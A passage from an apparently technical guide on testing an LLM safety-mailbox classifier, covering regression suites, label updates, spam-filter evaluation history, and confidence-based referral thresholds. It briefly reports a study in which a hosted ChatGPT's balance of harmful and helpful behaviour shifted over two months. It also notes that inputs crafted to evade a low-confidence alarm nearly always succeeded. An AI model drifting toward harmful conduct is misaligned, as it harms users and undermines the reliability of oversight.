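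In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* pointed out that the calculations in a typical LLM don't depend on the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed for inconsistent outputs. The paper also noted that multiplying the same matrices repeatedly on one chip gives identical results. Batch size matters because, when a server has few requests, the software may split one long sum among several processors and add up the parts.

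In the lab's experiment, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs. After the researchers made the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 runs gave the same output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that offers the same fix to people who run their own models. The lab's test used long answers, and a one-word label should vary far less.

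Customers of hosted models have to repeat their tests. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested old and new versions of two small models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, asking each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but the newer model did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. When Cacioli randomly swapped the two versions' results, as many as 299 losses could arise by chance, so 254 losses is not remarkable in itself. But the typical reliable change was a difference of nine correct answers out of ten, which is far too large for ordinary variation between runs.

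For the Llama models, Cacioli also made the usual comparison, with one run per version at temperature zero. It flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them showed no reliable change over ten runs. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably. At a temperature of 0.7, three runs per question would be enough for a reliability of 0.90, meaning that two such sets of runs would give closely matching pass rates. A classifier at temperature zero may need fewer runs.

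A reasonable plan for the mailbox is to run every archive case three times. The company can use the first run for McNemar's test, then run the 65 differing cases ten times on both versions to separate real changes from flips. The second and third runs of the other cases help find messages that passed the first time by luck.

A case that passes nine runs in ten should count as 0.9 in the accuracy estimate, not as a full pass, because each customer's message normally goes through the classifier only once. If ten such messages arrive in a year, the company can expect one to be misclassified. A drop from ten passes to nine is little evidence of a regression, because a case with a steady 95% pass rate will pass all ten runs about 60% of the time and exactly nine about 32% of the time.

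Anthropic's guide describes two measures for repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits tasks where someone can pick the best of several attempts, but it's useless for a two-label classifier, since guessing by coin toss would succeed at least once in five runs 97% of the time. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* runs succeed. If a case passes 90% of the time, its pass^k is 59% with five runs and 35% with ten. A company can use pass^k to find unstable cases, as long as it always uses the same *k*.

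### Rules for a release

The company should write its release rules before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to excuse the failures it finds. Anthropic recommends that a regression suite have a pass rate of nearly 100%, so that any drop signals a fault. Ma and colleagues argue that individual predictions change too often for each to serve as a test, and prefer to set thresholds for groups of similar cases. The two approaches can suit different parts of the suite.

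Some cases must always pass. For the mailbox, these might be 100 plain reports of burns and fires, together with the past misses that did the most harm. But results can flip between runs. If each of the 100 cases passes 99% of the time, all of them will pass in a single run only 37% of the time, so a rule that blocked a release after any failure would stop most releases even when the change had broken nothing. The company can instead rerun a failed case 20 times and block the release if it fails again. A case that fails once in a hundred runs would pass all 20 reruns about 82% of the time, compared with 12% for one that fails once in ten.

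For the other cases, the company sets a tolerated loss, say up to one point on the archive sample. The interval from −1.1 to +2.1 points includes a slightly larger loss, so the new prompt isn't ready, even though McNemar's test found no difference and the raw score went up. The company could test more cases or look for a better prompt. The URGENT cases need their own, smaller tolerance.

Groups such as closed cases, second-hand reports and long messages can also have their own thresholds, which catch damage that doesn't show in the average. But if 20 groups each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A fall in one group's score is therefore a reason to read its cases before deciding whether to block the release.

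The model version should stay fixed between releases. Many providers offer both a general name, which they can redirect to a newer model, and an identifier for one particular version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same general name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

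A model's behaviour can change even when its version is fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a change under a fixed Claude identifier, although Anthropic states that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind one. The model used its optional reasoning on 59% of runs in June and on all of them in a later test. One measure of its answers halved while another stayed exactly the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in all eight runs of a dated GPT-4o version in May 2026 and in none of eight in June. The researchers conclude from these results that OpenAI silently updated the model, but a change in the software that serves the model might also explain them. The company running the suite can guard against both possibilities by running a few hundred of its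 cases every week, even when it has changed nothing, and recording the date, model identifier and settings each time.

Rewriting a prompt until it passes every test in a suite can also fit the prompt to those tests. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio moves its prompts to a new model. Its engineers run a set of test tasks, rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail and repeat until everything passes. They then run regression tests on the current workload and extend the first set if anything fails. The first migration took a couple of months, and with this method a migration takes a couple of weeks.

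To detect overfitting to the visible suite, the company keeps a hidden set of perhaps 500 recent messages that the prompt's authors never see. Someone else runs it once for each proposed release and reports only the totals. If the visible score has risen from 94% to 97% over several edits while the hidden score has stayed at 94%, most of the gain is probably overfitting. With 500 cases, the hidden score has a standard error of about one point, so a one-point gap is weak evidence. Each release decision also reveals something about the hidden set, and authors who try again after every rejection will slowly fit their prompts to it. The company should replace the hidden set with newer messages every few months and move the old ones to the visible suite.

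### When the criteria change

These comparisons are only valid if the expected labels are still right. When the company decides that a melted plug counts as a fire, some existing labels become wrong. A classifier that follows the new rule would fail those cases, and an engineer who trusted the suite might change the prompt until the classifier followed the old rule again.

A policy change can make many labels out of date. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 50,000 social-media posts about conflict between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. A policy change altered the labels of 10,000 posts, so a classifier that applied the new policy perfectly would have scored 80% against the old labels.

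To find the expired labels, the company needs to know why each message has its label. If the suite records the version of the criteria and the clause that decided each label, the company can list every message labelled ROUTINE because it reports no fire. Annotators then relabel those that mention melting, without seeing the classifier's answers. A message about a melted plug in a closed case stays ROUTINE because the clause about closed cases still applies. A search for "melted" will miss "the plug went soft and dripped", so the annotators should also check a random sample of the remaining messages. If they find several expired labels there, they need a wider search.

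The new rule also makes some edge cases obsolete. A minimal pair contrasting a melted plug with a burning one no longer tests a boundary, so the company needs a pair that tests the new boundary, perhaps a melted plug and one that was only warm. The company should keep the old labels under the old version number in case it has to return to the earlier criteria.

The company should run McNemar's test only on the cases unaffected by the new labels, where a correct edit changes nothing. The old prompt is wrong by definition on the messages about melted plugs, because their labels have changed, so including them would make any new prompt look better. The company should separately count how many of those messages the new prompt marks URGENT.

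Old labels can also remain outside the suite, in the prompt's examples, the archive from which the system retrieves similar cases, the instructions for an LLM judge and any fine-tuning data. The system in *CaseLaw* retrieves the 16 most similar past posts from a library of 40,000 and lets those that are similar enough vote on the label, so Lu and colleagues adapt it to a new policy by relabelling the library, without changing the models. In such a system, one forgotten label will usually lose the vote, but if nobody relabels the old messages about melted plugs, their votes will override the new rule every time. The company should therefore release the new criteria, the relabelled examples and the relabelled suite together, under one version number.

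## How are spam filters validated, and what carries over?

Spam filters have separated unwanted bulk email (spam) from legitimate mail (ham) for more than two decades, while spammers have tried to get around them. Filter builders face most of the problems described so far: doubtful labels, errors that nobody sees, hostile senders and updates that break things. The appliance company can borrow many of their methods, but some depend on advantages that its safety mailbox lacks.

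### A score and a threshold

Most spam filters add up evidence. SpamAssassin, a free filter, had about 800 rules in 2008. Each rule looks for one feature and adds or subtracts points if it finds it. A message that reaches 5 points normally counts as spam. One message, with a link that imitated Western Union's name by using two v's for the w, received 10.2 points:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| The link is on one list of known spam sites | 4.1 |
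| The link is on another such list | 3.0 |
| The link's address ends in "biz" | 2.0 |
| The sender gives no real name | 1.0 |
| The message names no recipient | 0.1 |
| Word statistics put the chance of spam at 40% to 60% | 0.0 |

The two lists alone were enough to block the message, while its wording contributed nothing.

A statistical filter learns the points from labelled mail. Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo, who ran the best-documented public tests of spam filters, entered one himself in 2007. Cormack's filter used logistic regression on sequences of four characters, which worked much better than whole words. If *x*ᵢ is 1 when a message contains sequence *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that sequence, a basic version computes

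*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

and estimates the chance of spam as 1 / (1 + e^−*s*). Training raises the weights of sequences in spam messages and lowers the weights of those in ham, by more when the estimate was further off. Short sequences help against deliberate misspellings. A spammer who writes "m0rtgage" with a zero still leaves "rtga", "tgag" and "gage", three of the five sequences in the correct spelling.

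Both kinds of filter compare a score with a threshold. Raising the threshold misclassifies less ham but lets through more spam. The operator can do this without retraining the filter.

SpamAssassin combines hand-written rules with learned points. In a procedure called a mass-check, about seven volunteers sort their own mail by hand, roughly a million messages in all, and run every rule over it. They submit the resulting logs, which the project largely takes on trust, according to its documentation. Software then searches for the points that put as many messages as possible on the right side of the threshold, while also aiming for a particular rate of false positives. Up to version 3.0.0, it used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies sets of points and keeps the better ones. According to SpamAssassin's wiki, later versions use a faster method that adjusts a single artificial neuron.

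The million messages are weaker evidence than they sound because they come from about seven people, some of them SpamAssassin developers. If their mail differs from a hospital's or a travel agent's, more messages from the same seven people won't make the sample representative of either.

### Replaying the mail in order

TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, ran a Spam Track from 2005 to 2007. According to *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006), the first year's purpose was to provide controlled experiments rather than to find the best filter. That year the organisers tested 53 filters on 318,482 messages from four collections.

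Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* describes how to test a spam filter on messages in the order they arrived. A program gives the filter the oldest message in the collection, and the filter answers "spam" or "ham" and returns a score. The program records both, gives the filter the correct label to learn from, and moves on to the next message. The filter therefore classifies each message without having learned from later mail. In the common alternative, researchers shuffle the messages and repeatedly hold out a tenth of them for testing, so a filter can train on next month's spam before classifying this month's.

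Three of the collections were private. The filters' makers submitted their software, and the owners of the mail ran it. For the public collection, the organisers took about 43,000 messages that US regulators had released from the energy company Enron and added about 50,000 spam messages from 2005. They altered the spam's dates, names and addresses so that it seemed to have reached Enron in 2001 and 2002. To find traces that would identify the added spam, they trained two filters on the mixture and examined what the filters had learned. They removed the handful of traces they found, such as wrong uses of daylight saving time. The results on this artificial collection differed from the private results no more than the private results differed from one another, although Cormack and Lynam had expected large anomalies.

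The organisers also had to correct the labels. One mailbox belonged to "Mr. X", who had reported his filter's mistakes as he read his mail. Cormack and Lynam ran several filters over its 49,086 messages and reread every message on which a filter disagreed with the current label. After five rounds, they had changed 421 labels from ham to spam and 8 from spam to ham. With the original labels, a perfect filter would have seemed to lose about 4.5% of the ham. The open-source filter Bogofilter actually lost 0.08%, so the wrong labels would have hidden its performance. Rereading only the disagreements misses any wrong label that all the filters reproduce.

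Some labels depended on facts outside the message. The track defined spam as unwanted email sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship with the recipient. The Enron mail contained many announcements of sports betting pools, which annotators first labelled as spam and later as ham. A betting announcement looks much the same whether or not the recipient has subscribed. The annotators eventually used a search tool to find all the messages from one sender, then labelled them together. This would also help the appliance company's annotators, for example when a customer describes a burn in one message and writes only "still waiting" in the next.

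### Two error rates and a curve

The TREC organisers reported two error rates. The ham misclassification rate (hm) is the share of ham, or legitimate email, that the filter puts in the spam folder, and the spam misclassification rate (sm) is the share of spam that it lets into the inbox. They left out accuracy because tuning a filter for it can produce a threshold that doesn't suit the filter's purpose.

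For people who want one number, the organisers combined the two rates into the logistic average misclassification rate:

lam = logit⁻¹((logit(hm) + logit(sm)) / 2), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The logit of a rate is the logarithm of its odds. If a filter loses 0.1% of ham and lets through 2% of spam, the logits are −6.91 and −3.89. Their mean is −5.40, which converts back to a lam of about 0.45%. The ordinary average would be 1.05%, almost all of it from the spam error rate. Halving the odds of either error lowers lam by the same amount.

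Because filters return scores, testers can also work out what would have happened at other thresholds. Plotting the two error rates for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the chance that a random spam message scores higher than a random ham message. Good filters come so close to 100% that the organisers reported the area above the curve instead. These are the results of four filters on all four collections combined:

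| | hm | sm | lam | Area above the curve | sm with hm set to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijsSPAM2 | 0.38% | 1.24% | 0.69% | 0.051% | 3.78% |
| Bogofilter | 0.09% | 10.86% | 1.02% | 0.210% | 9.86% |
| DSPAM, trained on errors | 0.58% | 1.88% | 1.05% | 0.987% | 83.68% |
| 621SPAM1 | 2.20% | 1.23% | 1.65% | 1.008% | 4.36% |

Bogofilter and DSPAM have nearly the same logistic average misclassification rate (lam). On the 205,253 legitimate and 113,129 spam messages, however, Bogofilter lost about 1,000 fewer legitimate messages than DSPAM and let through about 10,000 more spam messages. It better suits users who would rather delete ten spam messages than lose one legitimate message.

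The last column shows how much changing a filter's threshold can help. 621SPAM1, from IBM Research, lost far too much ham at its own threshold. With a stricter one, it would have lost only 0.1% of the ham and let through 4.36% of the spam. At the same rate of lost ham, DSPAM would have let through 84% of the spam. The area above the curve is almost the same for the two filters, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

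621SPAM1 also had a bug that made it fail on every message larger than 100 kilobytes. The organisers' 150-message sample for trial runs might not have revealed it. Replaying complete mailboxes tests the surrounding code as well as the classifier, as does the company's practice of running old mail through its whole decision pipeline.

### Why a lost message costs more

A spam message in the inbox takes a second to delete, though a large number of them can cause a reader to overlook something important. A legitimate message in the spam folder may never reach its reader. How much harm that does depends on what the message says and whether the reader notices it's missing. A traveller will search for an electronic ticket that hasn't arrived, but nobody searches for an unexpected message from a spouse that says "come home right away". Cormack and Lynam compare the two error rates to a car's deaths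 per 100 million kilometres and its fuel consumption. Engineers want to lower both, but adding them together makes no sense.

A buyer still has to choose a product, so commercial tests assign a weight to lost legitimate email. Virus Bulletin, a security publication that certifies email filters in its VBSpam tests, penalises a false positive several times as heavily as missed spam. With a factor of five, for example, a filter that catches 99.9% of spam but blocks 0.5% of legitimate email scores 99.9 − 5 × 0.5 = 97.4, while one that catches only 99% of spam but blocks no legitimate email scores 99. A test can't determine the right factor, because that is a judgment about what readers value.

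Filters can also do harm by delaying mail. Grooten (2015) introduced a measure of this delay in *VBSpam comparative review September 2015* and found that products rarely held up mail. All full products in that test earned certification, for the first time since July 2014.

The VBSpam test for the second quarter of 2026 publicly covered ten full products and one open-source filter. Răileanu and Luca (2026) explain in *VBSpam email security comparative review* that the makers of half the products tested chose private testing, and those results remain unpublished. If makers of weaker products prefer private tests, the published results make the market look better than it is.

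### Filters that need constant upkeep

Spammers can install a public filter such as SpamAssassin and rewrite a message until it passes. They also exploit features that count in a message's favour. Many filters accept mail from addresses in the recipient's address book, so spammers forge senders who are likely to be in it. Before calculating new scores, SpamAssassin's developers therefore look for unfamiliar rules that match a lot of ham (legitimate mail). SpamAssassin's *Running the GA to generate scores* recommends disabling or withholding these rules, because spammers could easily forge the features they reward.

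The full mass-check happens rarely because, as SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* says, it takes a lot of time and labour. The project makes smaller updates between full checks. Its change log for 18 January 2013 records new scores for recently added rules, a batch of automatically generated rules and a check on rules promoted to regular use, all within six hours.

This kind of learning kept up with spammers, at least for a time. The 2006 Spam Track included newer mail from two people whose mailboxes it had used the year before. Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, reports that the newer mail was no harder to classify and concludes that spammers had not defeated content-based filters. Mail from two people can't support such a general conclusion alone, but the public collections also supported it. The mix of mail did change, with the share of spam in one mailbox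 rising from 11% to 23%.

Current attacks depend less on suspicious wording. In the first quarter of 2026, Răileanu and Luca again saw varied emails that relied on social engineering, meaning attempts to manipulate the reader. In the second quarter, attackers increasingly hid threats behind ordinary business processes. A fake invoice can use the same words as a real one, so a filter needs evidence that the sender can't write into the message, such as the lists of known spam sites. An LLM classifier given only the text has no such evidence. The appliance company could supply some, for example by checking whether the customer ever bought the product.

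### What carries over to an LLM classifier

The company can replay its mail in order of arrival. If the prompt and model never change, the order doesn't affect individual decisions, but grouping the results by week shows whether accuracy falls when customers start writing about new products. Order matters more if the system retrieves similar past messages with their labels. For example, a message about a melting heater might arrive on 3 March, and a clerk might label a similar one on 5 March. In a test that ignores dates, the classifier would have access to the later label and do better than it could have on 3 March. The replay program should hide each label until the date a clerk supplied it.

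Separate rates for false positives and false negatives carry over unchanged. In both systems, one kind of error is worse, but it isn't the same kind. A spam filter's worst mistake is a false positive, which blocks a legitimate message, while the mailbox's is a false negative, which leaves an injury report waiting in the ROUTINE queue. If the company flagged messages only when the evidence was strong, as spam filters do, it would miss more injuries.

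Relabelling carries over too. The TREC organisers treated their labels as provisional and corrected them each time another filter disagreed. The company can do the same whenever it tries a new model, provided it also rereads some messages where every model agrees with the label. The organisers also searched their altered spam for traces, and the same check is useful for invented test messages. If all the hand-written injury reports lack a greeting or an order number, a classifier may handle them differently from real ones. To find such differences, the company could train a simple filter to separate invented messages from real ones and look at the features with the largest weights.

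### Four advantages the mailbox may lack

An LLM classifier often returns only a label. Without a score, the company cannot plot an ROC curve or adjust a threshold. It can add "when in doubt, choose URGENT" to the prompt, but nobody knows in advance how far this will shift the error rates, and it may change decisions in cases that were not in doubt. Some providers return the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which can serve as a score. The DSPAM example shows that the company would have to test whether such a score is useful at the error rate it needs.

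Spam filters also receive many corrections from users, and the TREC results show how much they depend on them. In 2005 the filters received the right label immediately after every message, which no real user provides. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack) describes a more realistic test, in which labels arrived after an average delay of 500 to 1,000 messages, depending on the collection. Nine filters ran on four collections each, and the delay made the results worse in 34 of the 36 cases. On the English public collection, the area above the ROC curve for OSBF-Lua, probably the best filter that year, rose from 0.054% to 0.167%. *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack) adds tests in which some users never reported errors and others in which the filter could request only a limited number of labels. Sculley and Wachman, who entered that year, nearly matched the results of full feedback with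 a small fraction of the labels by choosing which messages to ask about.

The safety mailbox gets far fewer corrections than a spam filter does, and hardly any of them concern missed injuries. The customer can't correct the label because she never sees it. Email users also report missed spam more often than wrongly filtered mail, since they read the inbox every day and may never open the spam folder. If the company collects only the corrections that are easy to get, most will be about false alarms, and its edits to the prompt will tend to make the classifier flag fewer messages.

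A learning filter also has the advantage of retraining on each error. When a user marks a new kind of spam, the filter adjusts its weights and may catch the next copy. An LLM classifier with a fixed prompt makes the same mistake on all 300 messages about the melting heater unless someone edits the criteria or adds an example. But a fixed classifier is easier to test. A TREC score describes a filter together with the corrections it received, and the filter's weights change during the replay. A fixed classifier's regression results stay relevant until the prompt or model changes.

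Finally, email users have a spam folder, where someone expecting a ticket can find it and move it back. The ROUTINE queue is a little like this, since the message still exists and someone will read it within a week. Other systems have no equivalent. If a marketplace deletes a listing or an insurer sends an automatic refusal, the affected person has to notice the mistake and prove it.

A large advantage of an LLM classifier is that it can use a new written rule without new labelled examples. SpamAssassin's developers can also write a rule immediately, but they have to guess its score or wait for the next score update. By default, SpamAssassin gives an unscored rule 1 point, which is too little to block a message by itself.

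### LLMs against trained filters

*Zero-Shot Spam Classification with LLMs*, a blog post from around the release of Llama 4, describes a small experiment that tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on trec07p, the public collection from the 2007 Spam Track. The model failed to classify 14.1% of the emails because it answered "unsure" or returned unusable text. It was right on 86% of the rest, or 74% of all emails if the unclassified ones count as errors. A logistic regression filter trained on three quarters of the collection had reached more than 99% accuracy.

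The LLM was also far slower. It took an hour on a graphics processor to classify a fifth of the emails, while the filter could train on and classify the whole collection in less than an hour on an ordinary processor. The LLM's setup wasn't optimised, but it also needs far more computation. The filter multiplies and adds about 100,000 pairs of numbers for each email, while the LLM has to calculate with 3 billion parameters.

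We can't conclude much about current models from this comparison. The LLM was very small. It received the body of each email and the label names but no definition of spam, so it had to rely on the everyday meaning of the word, while the filter had tens of thousands of labelled examples from the same source. The post gives only accuracy, so we can't tell how much legitimate mail either one marked as spam. The phishing test by Li and colleagues, described earlier, used larger models but didn't include a filter trained on similar mail.

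OpenAI likewise says of content moderation, in its report on the gpt-oss-safeguard models, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform these models reasoning from a policy. It suggests that training a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks. The report gives no figures for this, but OpenAI has little reason to understate its own product's performance, so the remark deserves some weight.

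An organisation can act on this only if it has enough labels. An email provider quickly collects tens of thousands of user reports, though it has to clean them before use. For the appliance company's mailbox, written criteria are the practical choice. The company receives about 2,400 urgent messages a year, so it would need more than four years to collect 10,000, and some of those labels would become outdated whenever it changed the criteria.

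An organisation can also use a small classifier and an LLM together. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that its Safety Reasoner assesses, because its policy-reading models are too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. If the small classifier passes on 98% of violations and the LLM catches 95% of those, the pair catches 93%. A test that feeds violations straight to the LLM would not count the ones the classifier misses. *Zero-Shot Spam Classification with LLMs* proposes using an LLM at the beginning instead, to find likely examples of a rare class for people to label. The organisation can then train a small filter on those labels and stop paying for the LLM.

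### "Spam filters make mistakes too"

People sometimes defend an LLM classifier by pointing out that everyone relies on spam filters, even though all of them make mistakes. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a classifier that is right on every input, because email would be much less useful without spam filters.

The comparison with spam filters justifies accepting a classifier's errors only if those errors resemble a spam filter's. Most of a spam filter's mistakes are easy to see and quick to fix. A reader notices spam in the inbox immediately and can delete it in a second. The mailbox's false alarms are much the same. The safety officer spends a minute on a message about burned toast and sends it to the other queue. The comparison is therefore fair for these 396 messages a month.

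It fails for the ten missed injuries, because a mistake can go unseen for up to a week, and in that time the same kind of heater can burn someone else. The classifier also makes its most serious mistake about 13 times as often as ijsSPAM2 did. It misses 5% of urgent messages, while ijsSPAM2 lost 0.38% of legitimate mail in 2005.

The argument holds only if an error has all three properties. When a model labels news reports for a political scientist, one wrong label does almost no harm and is easy to correct. But nobody rereads 50,000 reports, so if the model always counts rallies as protests, the error goes into the published result.

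Our trust in spam filters is also weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because people who rarely open the spam folder don't know how many legitimate messages they have lost.

A better argument compares the classifier with the people who would otherwise sort the mail, since they make mistakes too. William Yerazunis, who develops spam filters, carefully sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and disagreed with himself on three. Hotmail users who sorted a random selection of their own mail were wrong on about 3% of it. In the mailbox, the clerks missed an estimated 480 injuries a year, compared with about 120 for the classifier. The estimate for the clerks is rough, but even half of it would be twice the classifier's number. This is a reason to prefer the classifier to the clerks, but it doesn't justify leaving the 120 reports the classifier misses in the queue for a week.

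## What should happen to the decisions that will still be wrong?

The mailbox classifier makes 406 wrong decisions a month. More testing can lower that number but won't bring it to zero. The company can limit the harm by having people read the messages on which the classifier is unsure, checking unflagged messages for misses, and keeping a way to undo wrong labels. All of this takes people's time, so the company first has to judge how much harm an error does.

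### The price of an error

In 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency launched a chatbot that had to answer 90% of taxpayers' questions correctly. According to Western Standard's *CRA chatbot gave wrong answers 10% of the time*, managers wrote that no generative AI system can reach 100%, but the agency didn't explain why one wrong answer in ten was acceptable. An accuracy target can't settle that because it doesn't account for how much harm a wrong answer does or who is harmed.

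Suppose a false alarm in the mailbox costs $1, for a minute of the safety officer's time, and a missed injury costs $500 on average, including any further injuries during the week's delay. If *p* is the probability that a message is urgent, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $1, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × $500. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1/501, or about 0.2%.

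The officer should therefore see a message with a 1% chance of being urgent, even though it is almost certainly ROUTINE. Before classification, every message has that chance, so without a classifier the officer should read all the mail. After classification, the average unflagged message has a 0.05% chance (10 in 19,414), so the company can leave it in the queue.

At these prices, the classifier's errors cost 396 × $1 + 10 × $500 = $5,396 a month. Reading everything would cost $19,800 in false alarms. The comparison depends heavily on the $500, which is a guess. The right figure can't be found by testing, just as it couldn't for lost email. If a miss costs more than about $1,940, reading everything is cheaper, provided the officer misses nothing. A company that sells heaters might well put the cost of a missed burn above that.

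### Deciding or referring

The 0.05% is an average, and some unflagged messages are much more likely than others to be urgent. With referral, the classifier decides a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and a person decides the rest. The threshold determines both the coverage, which is the share of cases the classifier decides, and the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

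In the mailbox, the officer already reads everything labelled URGENT, so only ROUTINE labels need a threshold. Suppose the company tries two:

| Refer ROUTINE labels with confidence below | Messages referred | Labels left standing | Misses among them | Error rate | Cost of reading and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no referral) | 0 | 19,414 (100%) | 10 | 0.052% | $5,000 |
| 90% | 400 | 19,014 (97.9%) | 6 | 0.032% | $3,400 |
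| 99% | 2,400 | 17,014 (87.6%) | 4 | 0.024% | $4,400 |

Four of the 400 least certain messages (1%) report injuries, well above the 0.2% at which reading messages saves as much as it costs. Only two of the next 2,000 (0.1%) do, so reading those would cost $2,000 and save $1,000. The company should choose the threshold that sends only the first 400 to be read, even though the stricter one has a lower error rate.

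This works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, 400 referred messages would contain a missed injury about once every five months.

### How well does confidence predict errors?

A company can estimate the model's confidence in a decision by asking it for a percentage, reading the probability of the label's token, running the model several times and counting how often the answers agree, or comparing the answers of different models. Researchers often score these estimates by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the estimate is no better than chance at separating correct decisions from wrong ones.

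Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared the first three kinds of signal on four classification datasets. These are the averages for Qwen3-32B, an open model:

| Signal | Area under the curve | Cost, with the label alone as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four runs | 0.57 | 4.0 |
| Probability of the label's token | 0.62 | 1.0 |
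| Stated percentage | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| Stated percentage, adjusted by token probabilities | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| Average stated percentage over four runs | 0.68 | 6.8 |

None of these is a strong signal. The stated percentage is also coarse. On a set of film-review sentences, the model used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Refusing to decide the least certain 23.6% of sentences gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% required moving to the next available value, which meant refusing 39.7%.

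The proposed remedy uses the probabilities the model assigns to digits. When the model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to other digits in each position, and averaging over these gives hundreds of distinct values. Using these averaged scores, the model had to refuse only 28.1% of the sentences to reach 98% accuracy. The method needs token probabilities, which some providers don't return. Agreement among four runs also has few distinct values, because with two labels the runs can only split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2.

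Other studies rank the signals differently. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), stated confidence scored 0.74 and token probabilities 0.76. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further runs. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 trivia questions, on which the models made nine and eight errors. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning also moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

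Small models may be unreliable when asked to state their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers, so the company has to compare the signals on its own improvement cases.

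Agreement can be misleading because a model may repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the runs gave the same answer. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly less than the 52% across all cases. A mailbox classifier faces much easier questions and would make fewer errors, but if it misreads the clause about closed cases, it may do so in every run.

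A second model can catch some of these errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model, and referring cases where this value is high. The second model should come from another provider. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* reports that agreement depended more on the underlying model than on the expert role assigned in the prompt, so asking one model to play five experts probably adds little. However, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

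None of this protects the company from hostile senders. Yao and colleagues found in their tests that a text written to evade a low-confidence alarm nearly always succeeded.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A company could pick the threshold that gave an acceptable error rate on past messages, but that rate may have been low by luck. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) describe a procedure that allows for this. They designed it for LLM judges that predict which of two texts people will prefer, but it works for any classifier with a confidence score.

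Take the routing agent with four destinations, which misroutes 7.5% of messages. The company wants at most 5% of the agent's own decisions to be wrong (α = 5%) and accepts a 10% risk that the procedure fails (δ = 10%). It draws 500 random messages that people have labelled, the calibration set, and runs the agent on them. It then starts at a strict threshold and works downwards. At each threshold it counts the decisions and errors and calculates the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors at least 10% of the time:

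| Confidence threshold | Decided | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 7 | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 5.6% |

The company stops at 0.95, the last threshold where the upper bound on the error rate is below 5%. The agent then decides roughly 60% of messages and refers the rest. At 0.90 the observed error rate also meets the target, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a true rate above 5%.

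With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold satisfies

P(the label matches the human label, given that the classifier decides) ≥ 1 − α.

Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, splitting the data at random 1,000 times. Their method decided 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of the splits, consistent with the minimum of 90% guaranteed by δ = 10%. GPT-4 with a threshold chosen by the observed error rate alone decided slightly more cases, 57.7%, but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits. The guarantee holds even when the confidence signal is poor, but the procedure then refers more cases.

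This guarantee is unsuitable for the safety mailbox because it doesn't limit missed injuries. A program that labels every message ROUTINE with full confidence would meet a 5% error limit while missing all 200 injuries.

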